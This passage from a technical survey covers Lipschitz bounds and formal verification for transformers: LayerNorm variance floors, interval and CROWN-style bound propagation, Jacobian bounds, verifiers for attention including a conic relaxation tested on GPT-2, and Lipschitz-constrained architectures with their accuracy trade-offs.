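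With pre-normalisation, the inputs to attention and the MLP always lie in a ball that depends only on the gains and biases, whatever the earlier layers output. The remaining condition is a lower bound on the token variance. Magarshak's constant for LayerNorm, the gain divided by $\epsilon$, assumes that this variance is at least $\epsilon$, although his theorem covers any two token sequences. He says the assumption holds with high probability on inputs drawn from the model's own distribution, but that does not justify a claim about every input. His constant is still valid when $\epsilon<1$, because it is then larger than the gain divided by $\sqrt\epsilon$, which is a valid bound for every token.

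A smaller constant requires proving the floor layer by layer. The proof starts by running the model on one prompt and recording the standard deviation of every token at every normalisation. If each input token then moves by at most $r_0$, and the residual steps so far have a combined constant of $C$ in the largest token norm, each token has moved by at most $Cr_0$, so its standard deviation is at least the recorded value minus $Cr_0/\sqrt d$. This bound gives the constant of the next normalisation, hence that of the next residual step, and so on up the stack.

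In the twelve-block example, suppose attention and the MLP each have a constant of 1, $d=768$, and every recorded standard deviation is at least 0.6. The sublayer constants stay below 2 as long as no token has moved by more than 2.77. Each residual step can triple the movement, so staying within this limit at the last normalisation requires $3^{23}r_0\le2.77$, or $r_0\le2.9\times10^{-11}$. The argument therefore proves the bound of $2.8\times10^{11}$ only on a ball whose radius is smaller than the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers near 0.6, which is $6\times10^{-8}$. With $r_0=0.001$, the argument fails at the ninth sublayer.

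If the recorded standard deviations are at least 11 instead, a floor of 10 allows a movement of 27.7, and each step multiplies the movement by at most 1.1. The bound of 9.8 then holds for $r_0$ up to 3.1, about 1 per cent of a token's length. But constants of 1 are optimistic, since the attention head in the earlier numerical example had a bound of 193 in this norm. With that constant and a standard deviation of 10, the bound still allows a single residual step to multiply the movement by about 20.

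## Computing tighter bounds over a region with a verifier

A bound derived from weight norms holds for every layer with those norms, so it is often far too large for a particular layer. A neural-network verifier is a program that uses the actual weights and a specified input set to compute ranges that provably contain the network's outputs. Most verifiers rely on bound propagation, which bounds each operation in turn from the input set to the output. This usually gives a range for the output, not a Lipschitz bound, but the same technique can also bound the Jacobian.

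### Interval and linear bounds on a small network

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

$$z_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad z_2=x_1-x_2,\qquad f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2).$$

Let each input vary by at most 1 around the point $(1,0)$, so that $0\le x_1\le2$ and $-1\le x_2\le1$. At the centre, $f=0$.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it. Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ both lie in $[-1,3]$, so both ReLU outputs lie in $[0,3]$, and IBP bounds $f$ between $-3$ and $3$. The true range is $-2$ to $2$. An output of $3$ would require $z_1=3$ and $z_2\le0$ at the same input, but $z_1$ reaches $3$ only at $(2,1)$, where $z_2=1$.

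Linear bound propagation retains some of these dependencies by bounding each unit with linear functions of its input instead of constants. The best-known method of this kind is CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. On $[-1,3]$, ReLU lies below the chord between its endpoints and above any line through the origin with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha z\le\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le\tfrac34(z+1).$$

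For an upper bound on $f$, CROWN takes the upper line for the first unit, which enters with a plus sign, and the lower line for the second. A common rule sets $\alpha=1$ when the range extends further above zero than below, as it does here. Substituting for $z_1$ and $z_2$ gives

$$f(x)\le\tfrac34(x_1+x_2+1)-(x_1-x_2)=-\tfrac14x_1+\tfrac74x_2+\tfrac34 .$$

The maximum of the linear function over this box is its value at the centre (0.5) plus the radius times the sum of the absolute coefficients (2), so $f\le2.5$ and, by symmetry, $f\ge-2.5$. A later version, $\alpha$-CROWN, optimises the slopes. The best slope here is $\alpha=3/4$, which cancels $x_1$ and leaves $f\le1.5x_2+0.75\le2.25$.

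In a deeper network, the program repeats the substitution layer by layer, from the output back to the input. Each step is an elementary inequality, so a separate checker or a proof in Lean can confirm it without repeating the search for good slopes.

Linear bounds improve quickly as the region shrinks. If each input may move by only 0.4, both $z_1$ and $z_2$ stay positive, so ReLU is linear on their ranges and CROWN finds the exact maximum of 0.8. IBP still gives 1.6 because it bounds the two units separately.

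### Displacement and slope

All of these numbers are displacement bounds: they limit how far $f$ can move from its value at the centre of the region. Dividing such a bound by the radius need not give a valid Lipschitz constant. For the earlier function $0.01\sin(1000t)$ and a radius of 1, it would give 0.01, while the true constant is 10.

Running the verifier at many centres does not close the gap. Suppose that around every point of a convex set, the output moves by at most $D$ within radius $r$. Walking from $X$ to $Y$ in steps of length at most $r$ takes no more than $\|Y-X\|/r+1$ steps, so

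$$\|f(Y)-f(X)\|\le D+\frac Dr\,\|Y-X\| .$$

The first $D$ remains even when $X$ and $Y$ are almost equal. In the error formula for a stack of approximate blocks, each block would then contribute its $D$ no matter how small the approximation errors were.

Converting a Lipschitz bound into an output bound does not have this problem. The small network's true Lipschitz constant on the box is 2, with inputs measured by their largest entry. Multiplying by the radius gives a displacement bound of 2, which is exact and tighter than CROWN's 2.5. A verifier that can prove this constant is therefore useful even to someone who only needs the output range.

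### Bounding the Jacobian itself

Where neither $z_1$ nor $z_2$ is zero, the Jacobian of the small network is the row

$$J=(\Delta_1-\Delta_2,\;\Delta_1+\Delta_2),$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the slope of unit $i$, either 0 or 1. When inputs are measured by their largest entry, the operator norm of a single row is the sum of its absolute entries. The product of the two layers' norms is $2\times2=4$. Bounding the entries separately gives $[-1,1]$ and $[0,2]$, hence a norm of at most 3.

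Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, automate and refine this calculation. (The "local" constant in the title is the Lipschitz constant on a small box around an input, not the Jacobian's norm at one input.) For a ReLU network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_n$, the chain rule computes the Jacobian from the last layer to the first:

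$$J_n=W_n,\qquad J_i=J_{i+1}\,\Delta_i\,W_i ,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is now the diagonal matrix of slopes in layer $i$. The idea is to treat this backward pass as a second network attached to the first, with $\|J_1\|_\infty$ as its output, and to run bound propagation on the combination.

The program first bounds the input of every ReLU unit. If a unit's range does not contain zero, its slope is fixed at 0 or 1. Otherwise the slope may be anything in $[0,1]$, which also covers the kink at zero, and the product of this slope with an entry $J$ of the later Jacobian satisfies

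$$\min(J,0)\le J\,\Delta\le\max(J,0).$$

Both limits are ReLU functions of $J$, up to sign, so chords bound them as before. Another chord bounds the absolute value of each entry of $J_1$. Substituting these lines back to the constant matrix $W_n$ gives an upper bound on $\|J_1\|_\infty$ over the region. Shi and colleagues prove that their lines for $J\Delta$ are the tightest for a single unit. An earlier algorithm, RecurJac, is the special case that uses constants instead of sloping lines when $J$ can have either sign.

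On the small network, these lines alone still give 3. The paper's other tool, branch and bound, splits the region by the sign of a unit's input and bounds each part separately. If $z_1\ge0$, then $\Delta_1=1$ and the entries are $1-\Delta_2$ and $1+\Delta_2$. Both are non-negative, so their absolute values add up to 2 whatever $\Delta_2$ is. Linear bounds keep this cancellation and give 2, whereas intervals give $1+2=3$. If $z_1\le0$, the entries are $-\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_2$, and their absolute values add up to at most 2, so one split is enough to prove the exact constant.

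The following averages over 100 test images compare the methods on image classifiers. The paper left out branch-and-bound for the last two rows to save time.

| Network and data | Product of norms | RecurJac | Linear bounds | With branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-layer MLP, MNIST | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 397 |
| 4-layer convolutional, MNIST | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 5,459 |
| 6-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | – |
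| 6-layer convolutional, TinyImageNet | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | – |

These bounds are much tighter than the product, but they can still be too weak to use. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a constant of 1.05 million allows a change of 1/255 in every pixel to move a CIFAR-10 score by up to about 4,100.

In tests on networks with 16 inputs, where an exact solver could sometimes finish, the linear bound became looser as the region grew. For a three-layer MLP with 64 units per hidden layer and a radius of 0.01, the linear bound was 15.49, which matched the exact constant to two decimals. At a radius of 0.2 it was 40.34, larger than the product of norms, 33.02, which holds for all inputs. Branch and bound reduced it to 32.70 in a minute. Since all these bounds are valid, a program should report the smallest. Tight lines for each unit don't guarantee a tight bound for the network. On one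 two-layer model, RecurJac gave 15.45 and the newer method gave 16.00 before branching.

The entry ranges can also prove that an output increases with an input throughout a region, which is true if the corresponding Jacobian entry is positive everywhere in it. Shi and colleagues used this to prove, for 98 of 100 people in a census dataset, that a model's predicted chance of a high income rises with hours worked per week.

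All the experiments measure inputs and outputs by their largest entry, and the paper warns that bounds for the Euclidean norm may be much looser. For example, a transformer block's Jacobian for 100 tokens of 768 entries each has 76,800 rows and columns. Suppose a program determines every entry to within 0.001. Errors of that size with random signs form a matrix of spectral norm about 0.55, but a bound based only on the entry ranges has to allow for all the errors having the same sign, which gives 76.8. With the largest-entry norm, the absolute errors in each row add up to 76.8 whatever their signs, so ignoring the signs does not loosen the bound.

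### Softmax, attention and normalisation

Shi and colleagues tested only MLPs and convolutional networks, but their method extends to activations such as GELU because it needs only the range of the activation's slope. Attention is harder because its slopes depend on all tokens. For instance, the key term in Castin and colleagues' Jacobian formula multiplies an attention weight, a token's distance from the average, and a transformed query token, all of which vary over the region. Linear bounds exist for each exponential, reciprocal and product involved, so a verifier could in principle bound the whole expression, but none published so far seems to do this for attention.

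The alternative is a formula. *SpecFormer* (2024) bounds the Lipschitz constant of attention on a Euclidean ball of radius $\delta_0$ around a sequence of $N$ tokens by

$$N(N+1)(B+\delta_0)^2\,\|W_V\|_2\big(\|W_Q\|_2\|W_K\|_2+1\big),$$

where $B$ measures the size of the inputs. For fixed $B$ this grows like $N^2$, compared with $\sqrt N$ for the bound on a product of token balls derived earlier. As printed, the formula also needs $B+\delta_0$ not to be small. With a single token the layer just multiplies by $W_V$, so its constant is $\|W_V\|_2$. If $W_Q=0$ and $B+\delta_0$ is below 0.71, the formula gives less than that.

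For the softmax step, ranges computed by a verifier already lead to a good Jacobian bound over a region. A weight is smallest when its own score is at the lower end of its range and all the others are at their upper ends:

$$\alpha_j\ge\Big(1+\sum_{l\ne j}e^{\,s_l^{\text{hi}}-s_j^{\text{lo}}}\Big)^{-1}.$$

Swapping the ends of the score intervals gives the largest possible weight. Ataei uses these limits in his analysis of attention. Take three keys with scores of 4, 0 and 0, each known to within 0.1. The first weight then lies between 0.957 and 0.971, and the others stay below 0.022. The row sums $2\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)$ of the softmax Jacobian are therefore at most 0.082, which bounds the Lipschitz constant of softmax on this set of scores in every $\ell_p$ norm. The universal bound is 1/2. Such limits on the weights can replace the cruder ones derived earlier to extend the formula of Yudin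 and colleagues to a region.

For normalisation, a derived bound can be much tighter than one from bound propagation. In the earlier example, a token of 768 entries with standard deviation 0.6 could move a Euclidean distance of 2.77 before its variance fell below 0.25. A program that uses only the fact that each entry may move by $r$ can guarantee that the variance stays above this level only up to $r=0.1$. It has to allow the standard deviation to change by as much as $r$, which is 27.7 times the largest change that a Euclidean move of $r$ can cause.

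### Verifiers for transformers

Work on output ranges has gone further. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) presented what they describe as the first verifier for transformers. It takes a sentence, lets the vectors of one or two words vary within a ball, and tries to prove that a sentiment classifier's label stays the same.

The new difficulty was the score, a sum of products $qk$ in which the query entry $q$ and the key entry $k$ both vary. If $q$ lies between $q^{\text{lo}}$ and $q^{\text{hi}}$, and $k$ between $k^{\text{lo}}$ and $k^{\text{hi}}$, then $(k^{\text{hi}}-k)(q-q^{\text{lo}})$ cannot be negative. Multiplying out gives a plane that lies above the product:

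$$qk\le k^{\text{hi}}q+q^{\text{lo}}k-q^{\text{lo}}k^{\text{hi}} .$$

The verifier bounds a product of two variables with one plane above it and a similar plane below it. It then bounds the exponentials in the softmax with straight lines, adds the results, bounds the reciprocal of the sum, and multiplies each exponential by that reciprocal, using the same kind of planes to bound the product. It bounds the product of attention weights and values in the same way.

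To save time, the program propagates linear functions of the perturbed words forwards through attention and substitutes backwards only through the other operations. On Yelp reviews, using models with hidden sizes reduced by 75 per cent, this took 26 seconds and certified an average Euclidean radius of 0.946. Substituting backwards through every operation took 140 seconds and certified 0.947, while a purely forward pass took 12 seconds but certified only 0.599.

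The main results show how depth affects the bounds. These are average Euclidean radii for changing one word in a Yelp review:

| Layers | IBP | Linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The last column comes from trying every word in the vocabulary, so it is an upper limit on the radius that any correct verifier could certify. The three-layer model was about as robust to word changes as the one-layer model, but its certified radius was about one-seventh as large. A vector that corresponds to no word might change the label at a shorter distance, so it is unknown how much of the gap between the certified radius and the upper limit is due to the verifier.

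There is a second plane above each product, which is exact on the two edges of the rectangle where the first is not:

$$qk\le k^{\text{lo}}q+q^{\text{hi}}k-q^{\text{hi}}k^{\text{lo}} .$$

In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) write the smaller of the two planes as the first minus a ReLU of their difference. Applying known linear bounds for ReLU then gives a weighted average of the planes, with any weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Their program either picks one plane by a rule or optimises the weight for every product.

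They ran 1,400 verification tasks on models with up to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. With a single layer, the gain over the 2020 verifier was small or negligible. With six layers, the optimised version certified radii up to 3.6 times as large, and the rule-based version up to 1.8 times. On TinyBERT, the certified radii were up to about 2.7 times as large. The rule-based version sometimes did worse than the 2020 verifier.

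Shi and colleagues removed the variance from LayerNorm in their models, which made the bounds tighter and kept the accuracy similar. Liu and colleagues also normalise without the variance in their standard models. These results therefore don't carry over to the usual pre-normalisation block, where LayerNorm divides by a varying standard deviation.

Zonotopes are another way to track dependencies. A zonotope represents each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each ranging over $[-1,1]$. If $q=3+0.1e_1$ and $k=2+0.1e_1$, then $q-k$ is exactly 1 because the symbol cancels. Linear operations are exact, but nonlinear ones introduce new symbols, so the number of symbols grows with depth. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) describes how a 2021 verifier by Bonaert and colleagues reduces the number of symbols and adds the constraint that the attention weights sum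 to 1. The 2022 paper itself uses mixed-integer programming to search for the exact smallest disturbance that changes the prediction, and it replaces softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear.

Verifiers can also bound softmax as one operation instead of splitting it into exponentials and a division. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives such bounds. According to Ataei, they are included in version 0.8.0 of auto_LiRPA, a bound propagation library. Andric's BlockCert applies the same library to the MLPs of TinyLlama, a small language model. Vertex-Softmax, a 2026 method summarised by Ataei, computes the tightest bound that score ranges allow for fixed values. It sorts the keys by value, then tries setting the scores of the top one, the top two and so on to their maximum and the rest to their minimum. With values 1, 0 and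 $-1$ and all scores in $[-0.5,0.5]$, the largest possible weighted average is 0.364. Bounding each weight separately gives 0.421, because it combines the first weight's maximum with the third's minimum, which no choice of scores can achieve together.

### The cost of bounding one operation at a time

At the centre of the rectangle, both planes above the product exceed it by the half-width of $q$ times the half-width of $k$. Any weighted average of the planes does too, so the choice of $\alpha$ doesn't change the gap there.

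If a query and a key with 64 entries each can both move within a Euclidean ball of radius 0.1, any single entry can move by up to 0.1. The excess at the centre is therefore 0.01 per product and 0.64 for the whole dot product. The corresponding term in the true score is the dot product of the two movements, which is at most 0.01 because neither movement can reach 0.1 in all 64 coordinates at once. Adding the separate maxima thus overestimates this term's maximum by a factor of 64.

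Ataei proves a general version for the second-order part of a network's response, which is what remains after subtracting the linear approximation at the centre. LayerNorm is an extreme case. If a token moves within a ball of radius $\rho$, the second-order part of its variance is at most $\rho^2/d$. Bounding the coordinates separately gives $(d-1)\rho^2/d$, which is 767 times as large in GPT-2 small.

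One way to certify several blocks is to linearise each at its actual input and bound the remainder, so the second-order terms of whole blocks matter. Ataei measured such remainders in four pairs of neighbouring GPT-2 blocks by perturbing one token and measuring the result along the direction to which a head of the next block was most sensitive. The sum of the terms' separate maxima was typically 140 times the true second-order maximum, and ranged from 33 to 722 times in individual cases. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the factor of 140 came from treating different directions as if they could all reach their maximum together. The rest came mainly from terms of opposite sign that cancel in the true response but not in the sum. For perturbations of up to 0.1 per cent of the token's length, CROWN's bound was 1.3 to 2.3 times that sum.

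### How hard one attention head is

These results concern particular methods. Ataei also asks how well any efficient program could do, for one head and one linear reading of its output, such as its direct effect on the difference between two scores. Each normalised token $z_j$ may vary in its own set. If $h_j$ is the value of token $j$ along the chosen direction, the task is to compute

$$p^*=\max_z\frac{\sum_je^{s_j}h_j}{\sum_je^{s_j}} .$$

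If the query and a key both vary in boxes, this is NP-hard even with two tokens and fixed values $h_j$. In the proof, the two tokens have entries $u$ and $u'$ between $-1$ and 1, their score is proportional to $u^\top Qu'$, and the output increases with the score. The largest score occurs at corners of the boxes, where every entry is $-1$ or 1. For a suitable $Q$ built from a graph, finding these corners amounts to dividing the graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges between them as possible, which is the NP-hard maximum cut problem.

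Approximating the answer can be just as hard. When the score between the two tokens ranges over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a bound within 1/200 of the output's total range, unless P = NP. The theorem concerns worst-case heads, not typical trained ones. It also depends on the corners of the boxes. If the two tokens instead lie in balls around zero and their values are fixed, the largest score is a spectral norm times the two radii, which is easy to compute. The complexity for balls with more keys or varying values is an open question.

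The difficulty disappears when the query is fixed. Asking whether the output can reach a level $\lambda$ is the same as asking whether

$$\sum_je^{s_j}(h_j-\lambda)\ge0$$

is possible. With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so the program can maximise the terms separately and then search for the $\lambda$ at which the maximum of the sum is zero.

Suppose one key is fixed with score 0 and value 0, and another has three candidate score-value pairs, $(0,1)$, $(1,0.8)$ and $(2,0.3)$. At $\lambda=0.5$ the fixed key contributes $-0.5$. The second candidate contributes the most, $e\times0.3=0.815$, so the sum is positive and the output can exceed 0.5. At $\lambda=0.6$ the largest sum is $-0.6+e\times0.2=-0.056$, which proves that the output cannot reach 0.6. The exact maximum is 0.585.

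The same method also solves the problem exactly when each token has a list of possible substitutes. If the query can change too, the method tries each query candidate in turn. With ten editable positions, including the query, and six options at each, it needs 324 scores between the query's options and those of the other nine tokens, instead of checking 60 million complete sequences. The method applies directly to text edits only in the first layer, where each normalised token depends on a single word, because in later layers one substitution changes many tokens together.

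### A conic relaxation and its results on GPT-2

For a query that varies over a convex set, Ataei replaces the exact problem with an easier one whose maximum is at least as large. The easier problem treats products, such as an attention weight times a token's movement, as new variables and arranges them in a matrix. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues for any real input, so the problem includes that condition as a constraint. It bounds the terms of the whole head together instead of bounding each multiplication separately.

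The program represents the softmax using the logarithm $t_j$ of each weight $\alpha_j$. The constraint $\alpha_j\ge e^{t_j}$ is convex, and the program can impose it exactly as an exponential cone, which gives the method its name. The opposite inequality is not convex, so the program replaces the exponential in it with a chord. On an interval of width $w$, the chord exceeds the exponential by at most about $w^2/8$ of the exponential's value, which is 0.5 per cent for $w=0.2$ and 0.125 per cent for $w=0.1$.

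The error therefore shrinks with the square of the radius. Halving the radius halves the widths of the intervals and divides the chord's error by four. The other errors, which come from query and key moving together and from weights and values moving together, shrink at the same rate. Ataei proves an explicit bound of the form $K\rho^2$ on the total error, where $\rho$ is the radius, and constructs a head for which the error is of this order. Since the output moves roughly in proportion to $\rho$, the error becomes negligible relative to the movement as the region shrinks. A simpler and much faster bound pairs the best possible weights with the best possible values, but its error shrinks only in proportion to $\rho$.

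The experiments cover all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five prompts of about 20 tokens. Ataei let every normalised token that a head reads move by a given fraction of its length, and bounded the output in the direction of its unperturbed value. The table gives the median overestimate as a fraction of the range over which the output actually moves, with the query and four other tokens varying:

| Movement of each token | IBP | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic relaxation |
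|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.0093 |
| 0.2% | 9.1 | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.019 |
| 0.5% | 15.3 | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

At 1 per cent, CROWN's overestimate is more than twice the range of the output, and the conic relaxation's is about a tenth of that range. The conic bound was tighter than CROWN and $\alpha$-CROWN in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. With a fixed query, it was tighter than CROWN by a factor of about 4.5, measured against the exact worst case. With a varying query, the reference was the largest output that a local search could find, so the overestimates in the table may be slightly too high.

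CROWN did better here than its reputation might suggest. Its error also shrank roughly in proportion to the square of the radius, though no theorem guarantees this. Optimising the slopes further with between 20 and 500 iterations of $\alpha$-CROWN changed the median ratio to the conic bound by less than 0.1 per cent.

These methods work only over small regions. GPT-2's attention scores are so sensitive that moving each token's vector by 0.4 per cent of its length is typically enough for the upper bound on some weight to reach $e$ times its lower bound. For larger movements, the chord becomes a poor approximation. Splitting a score's range in two and bounding each half separately can help. On one prompt, with a movement of 1 per cent, splitting with 24 solves per head reduced the median overestimate from 8.7 to 2.0 per cent of the output's range.

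The conic relaxation is much slower than CROWN. It takes a median of 22 seconds per head with five tokens and 382 seconds with thirteen, whereas CROWN takes 0.01 to 0.02 seconds. Each run also bounds movement in only one direction. A GPT-2 head writes into a 64-dimensional space, so bounding its movement in every direction could take 128 runs, two for each axis. With five tokens, that is about 47 minutes per head, and converting the results to a Euclidean bound can loosen it by another factor of 8.

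Even then, the result would be a displacement bound for one head around one prompt. The regions consist of normalised tokens, so the bound would not include the sensitivity of LayerNorm. It would also exclude the MLP and the other layers. Ataei names certification through several layers as the first extension of the theory.

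## Designing layers so that a small bound can be proved

Three operations give the standard block large constants. The attention constant grows with the square of the token length, the LayerNorm constant is 316 unless every token has some spread, and each residual connection adds 1 to a factor, with these factors multiplying across layers. A designer can replace these operations, limit the weights during training, or do both. Either choice restricts what the model can compute, so the designer usually has to weigh a smaller constant against lost accuracy.

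### Attention that is Lipschitz on all inputs

The L2 attention of *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* scores tokens by their squared distance and uses the same matrix for queries and keys:

$$s_{ij}=-\frac{|W_Q(x_i-x_j)|^2}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

For the earlier scalar tokens $0,t,-t$ with all weights equal to 1, dot-product attention from the first token is uniform, so the variance $2t^2/3$ grows without limit as $t$ increases. With the squared distance, the variance is $2t^2/(e^{t^2}+2)$. It peaks at 0.46 near $t=1.2$ and then falls, because a distant token loses attention faster than its squared distance grows. For $n$ tokens, the average squared distance under the attention weights, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, is at most $\phi^{-1}(n-1)$, where $\phi(x)=xe^{x+1}$. This bound is 4.4 for 1,024 tokens and 10.5 for a million.

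The bound depends on queries and keys sharing a matrix. Suppose the query of a scalar token $x$ is $x$ and its key is $2x$, and take the tokens $a$ and 0. The first query, $a$, is equally far from the keys $2a$ and 0, so the attention splits evenly however large $a$ is. Moving the second token by a small $h$ then changes the first output by about $(\tfrac12-a^2)h$, and the size of the coefficient grows without bound as $a$ increases.

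Each head also multiplies the averaged tokens by $W_Q^\top W_Q/\sqrt{d_k}$ before applying the value matrix. This removes the directions that $W_Q$ maps to zero. Tokens could otherwise lie arbitrarily far apart in those directions without losing any attention. With both changes, the Frobenius bound for the whole layer is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{d_k}}\,\big(4\phi^{-1}(n-1)+1\big)\Big(\sum_h\|W_Q^{(h)}\|_2^2\,\|W_V^{(h)}\|_2^2\Big)^{1/2}\|W_O\|_2 .$$

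For twelve heads with $d_k=64$, 1,024 tokens and all norms equal to 1, the L2 attention bound is 260. The dot-product layer with the same norms had a bound of 11,085, which holds only for inputs in a ball. Part of this difference arises because the extra factor in L2 attention shrinks its output at least eightfold. Scaling the output back up by a factor of 8 gives a bound of 2,080, which still holds for all inputs.

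*LipsFormer*, a design for vision transformers, keeps the dot product but divides each query, key and value $u$ by $\sqrt{|u|^2+\epsilon}$. It then multiplies the scores by a constant $\tau$ and the output by a constant $\nu$. The normalised vectors have length below 1, so the three-term derivation for dot-product attention carries over and gives

$$\frac{\nu}{\sqrt\epsilon}\Big[\sqrt n\,\|W_V\|_2+\tau\big(\sqrt n\,\|W_K\|_2+\|W_Q\|_2\big)\Big].$$

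With $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, $\tau=12$, $\nu=1$ and weight norms of 1, this is 428,000 for 1,024 tokens. *LipsFormer*'s own theorem is much looser, with a leading term of $2N(N-1)\nu\tau\|W_K\|_2/\sqrt\epsilon$. Newhouse and colleagues evaluate it with $N=128$, which they describe as the head dimension, and with the same settings it comes to $3.9\times10^8$.

*LipsFormer*'s official code reportedly sets $\epsilon$ to 0, which makes the slope of the normalising division unbounded near a zero vector. Raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-6}$ to $0.01$ would divide the Lipschitz constant of every attention layer by 100. For a query of length 8, this increase would change the normalised query by less than 0.01 per cent.

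### Replacing normalisation and the residual sum

*LipsFormer* also replaces LayerNorm with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean of a token's entries but does not divide by their standard deviation. In the version that Newhouse and colleagues implemented, with a learned gain and bias, its Lipschitz constant is at most the largest gain for every token, so no variance floor is needed. But unlike LayerNorm, CenterNorm does not bound token lengths, so the attention has to normalise its own inputs.

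The residual connection becomes $x+\alpha f(x)$ with a small learned weight $\alpha$, so a sublayer with Lipschitz constant $L$ multiplies the bound by $1+\alpha L$. If $\alpha=1/24$ and $L=1$, the bound for 24 sublayers is 2.66, compared with $2^{24}$, about 17 million, for ordinary residual connections. During training, the network also skips sublayers at random.

These replacements guarantee a finite constant, but not a small one. *LipsFormer* sets the spectral norms of the weight matrices at initialisation and then lets training change them. Newhouse and colleagues trained their version on text and computed a bound of about $10^{129}$ from the final weights. Each of the twelve attention layers contributes a factor of $1/\sqrt\epsilon=1{,}000$ to this bound, which multiplies it by $10^{36}$ in total.

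### Limiting weight norms during training

Newhouse and colleagues constrain the weight matrices after every training step, and found that this works best with Muon, an optimiser that keeps the operator norm of each update below a known limit. If that limit is the learning rate $\eta$ and each step first shrinks the weights by a factor $1-\lambda\eta$, the norm of the weights cannot grow past $1/\lambda$, because at that size the shrinkage cancels the largest possible update.

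Ordinary weight decay shrinks all singular values (the stretch factors of the matrix along its principal directions) by the same proportion. Their alternative, the spectral soft cap, acts mainly on the largest ones. It replaces each singular value $x$ with $x-ax^3$, then applies $x+ax^3$ to the result, with $a$ just large enough to undo the most growth an update can cause. If the cap is 1 and an update can add at most 0.01, $a=0.058$ brings a singular value of 1.01 back to 1 but lowers one of 0.5 only to 0.4997.

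Their architecture has no LayerNorm and uses the rescaled attention described earlier, with scores divided by $d_k$ and an output factor of 1/3. Write $\|\cdot\|$ for the largest RMS norm of any token. For queries $q$, keys $k$ and values $v$ as separate inputs, with their changes added up, they prove that attention has a Lipschitz constant of at most

$$\max\big(1,\ \|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|k\|)\big).$$

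Attention with scores divided by $d_k$ is 1-Lipschitz when no query, key or value has an RMS norm above 1. The dot product of two vectors of length $d_k$ is at most $d_k$ times the product of their RMS norms, so dividing by $d_k$ limits the change in any score to $\|\Delta q\|\|k\|+\|q\|\|\Delta k\|$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the RMS norm. The absolute changes in a row of attention weights add up to no more than the largest score change, and multiplying by $\|v\|$ bounds the effect on the output. A change in the values changes the output by at most the same amount.

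For a score scale $s$ other than $1/d_k$, the paper gives $\sqrt{s\,d_k}\,\max(1,\|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|k\|))$, which is too small as a bound in $q$, $k$ and $v$. For example, with two opposite keys that have opposite values, a query perpendicular to both keys, all RMS norms equal to 1 and $s\,d_k=8$, moving the query towards one key moves the output eight times as far, but the formula gives a bound of 2.83. The same argument as above gives the correct bound, $\max(1,\,s\,d_k\|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|k\|))$.

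In a model with 24 sublayers, the residual connection is the weighted average $\frac{23}{24}x+\frac1{24}f(x)$. If every weight matrix has an RMS operator norm of at most 1, each sublayer maps tokens of RMS norm at most 1 to tokens of RMS norm at most 1 and is 1-Lipschitz on them. The averages also have both properties, so the stack is 1-Lipschitz at any depth.

These limits also restrict how much attention one token can receive. With unit-norm queries and keys and a scale of $1/d_k$, every score lies between $-1$ and 1, and no token among 1,024 can receive more than 0.7 per cent of a position's attention. For one token to receive half of the attention, the scores must reach 3.47 in absolute value. Raising only the query and key norms to 1.86 allows this and increases the bound for twelve layers from 1 to 2.2. If all the caps rise to 2 instead, the bound is about $10^7$, because the token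 norms can then grow from layer to layer and the attention constant grows with their square. Separate caps for different matrices therefore seem worth trying before raising a single cap for all.

### Results for text models

The limits did little harm to the performance of small models. Newhouse and colleagues trained two MLPs to about 45 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The MLP trained with limits had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, compared with 7,619 for the one trained conventionally. A transformer with 2 million parameters, trained on the text of Shakespeare, predicted the next character with 60 per cent accuracy and had a bound below 2. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a public baseline that they say may not be carefully tuned. The transformer's weight norms were capped at around 2. If every norm were at that cap, the formulas would give about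 3 for its three MLPs alone, so the reported bound presumably uses the weights' actual norms.

The picture changes for transformers with 145 million parameters trained on internet text:

| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Newhouse and colleagues, hard cap | 8 | $10^{105}$ | 34.8% |
| Newhouse and colleagues, soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% |
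| *LipsFormer*, as they implemented it | none | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |
| Ordinary baseline | none | none | 39.4% |

The model that matched the baseline also needed four times as many training tokens. With a bound of $10^{264}$, or even $10^{105}$, the certified radius is effectively zero. The constraint is still useful in training, since the constrained models trained without LayerNorm, while the same architecture without weight limits diverged.

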